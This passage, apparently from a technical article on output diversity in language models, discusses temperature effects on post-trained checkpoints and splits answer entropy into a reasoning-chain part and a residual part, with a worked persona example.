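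Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the self-similarity of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT checkpoint from 99% to 77%, but had little effect on the checkpoints after DPO and reinforcement learning. These later checkpoints may assign almost all the probability to a few words at the points where a plot could branch. Sampling at a temperature of 1 doesn't change those probabilities, so the other branches would stay rare. A new instruction or a chain of thought in another language, by contrast, changes the text that the probabilities depend on.

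### Variety among reasoning paths

All of these studies measure the variety of answers. Karouzos and colleagues note that they did not measure the variety of the reasoning, which can be very different. Sixteen chains of thought could solve a geometry problem by several methods and all arrive at 50. Nearly identical chains could also end in different answers if the model gives several answers similar probabilities at the last step.

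The entropy of the answers, H(A), splits into two parts, much as the variance of persona answers did:

$$H(A) = I(A;C) + H(A\mid C)$$

The mutual information I(A;C) is the variation in the answers that comes from which chain of thought the model wrote. H(A|C) is the variation that remains when the model answers repeatedly after the same chain.

Suppose we ask a persona whether it would take a job abroad. Half of its chains of thought focus on family, and 90% of those end in no. The other half focus on adventure, and 90% of those end in yes. The answers are evenly split overall, so their entropy is 1 bit. After any one chain, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the choice of chain accounts for the other 0.53. If the persona also said yes half the time with thinking off, the entropy would be 1 bit there too. Comparing the two entropies would show no change, even though more than half of the variation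 with thinking on comes from the reasoning.

A researcher could measure the split by sampling many chains and then several answers after each one. Comparing internal activations, as Xu and Zhang did, doesn't measure it. A Hebrew chain and an English chain will produce different activations even if they contain the same steps, because the words differ.

When the chain of thought nearly determines the answer, sampling ten answers from one chain saves compute but gives almost the same answer ten times. Useful variety then requires ten separate chains.
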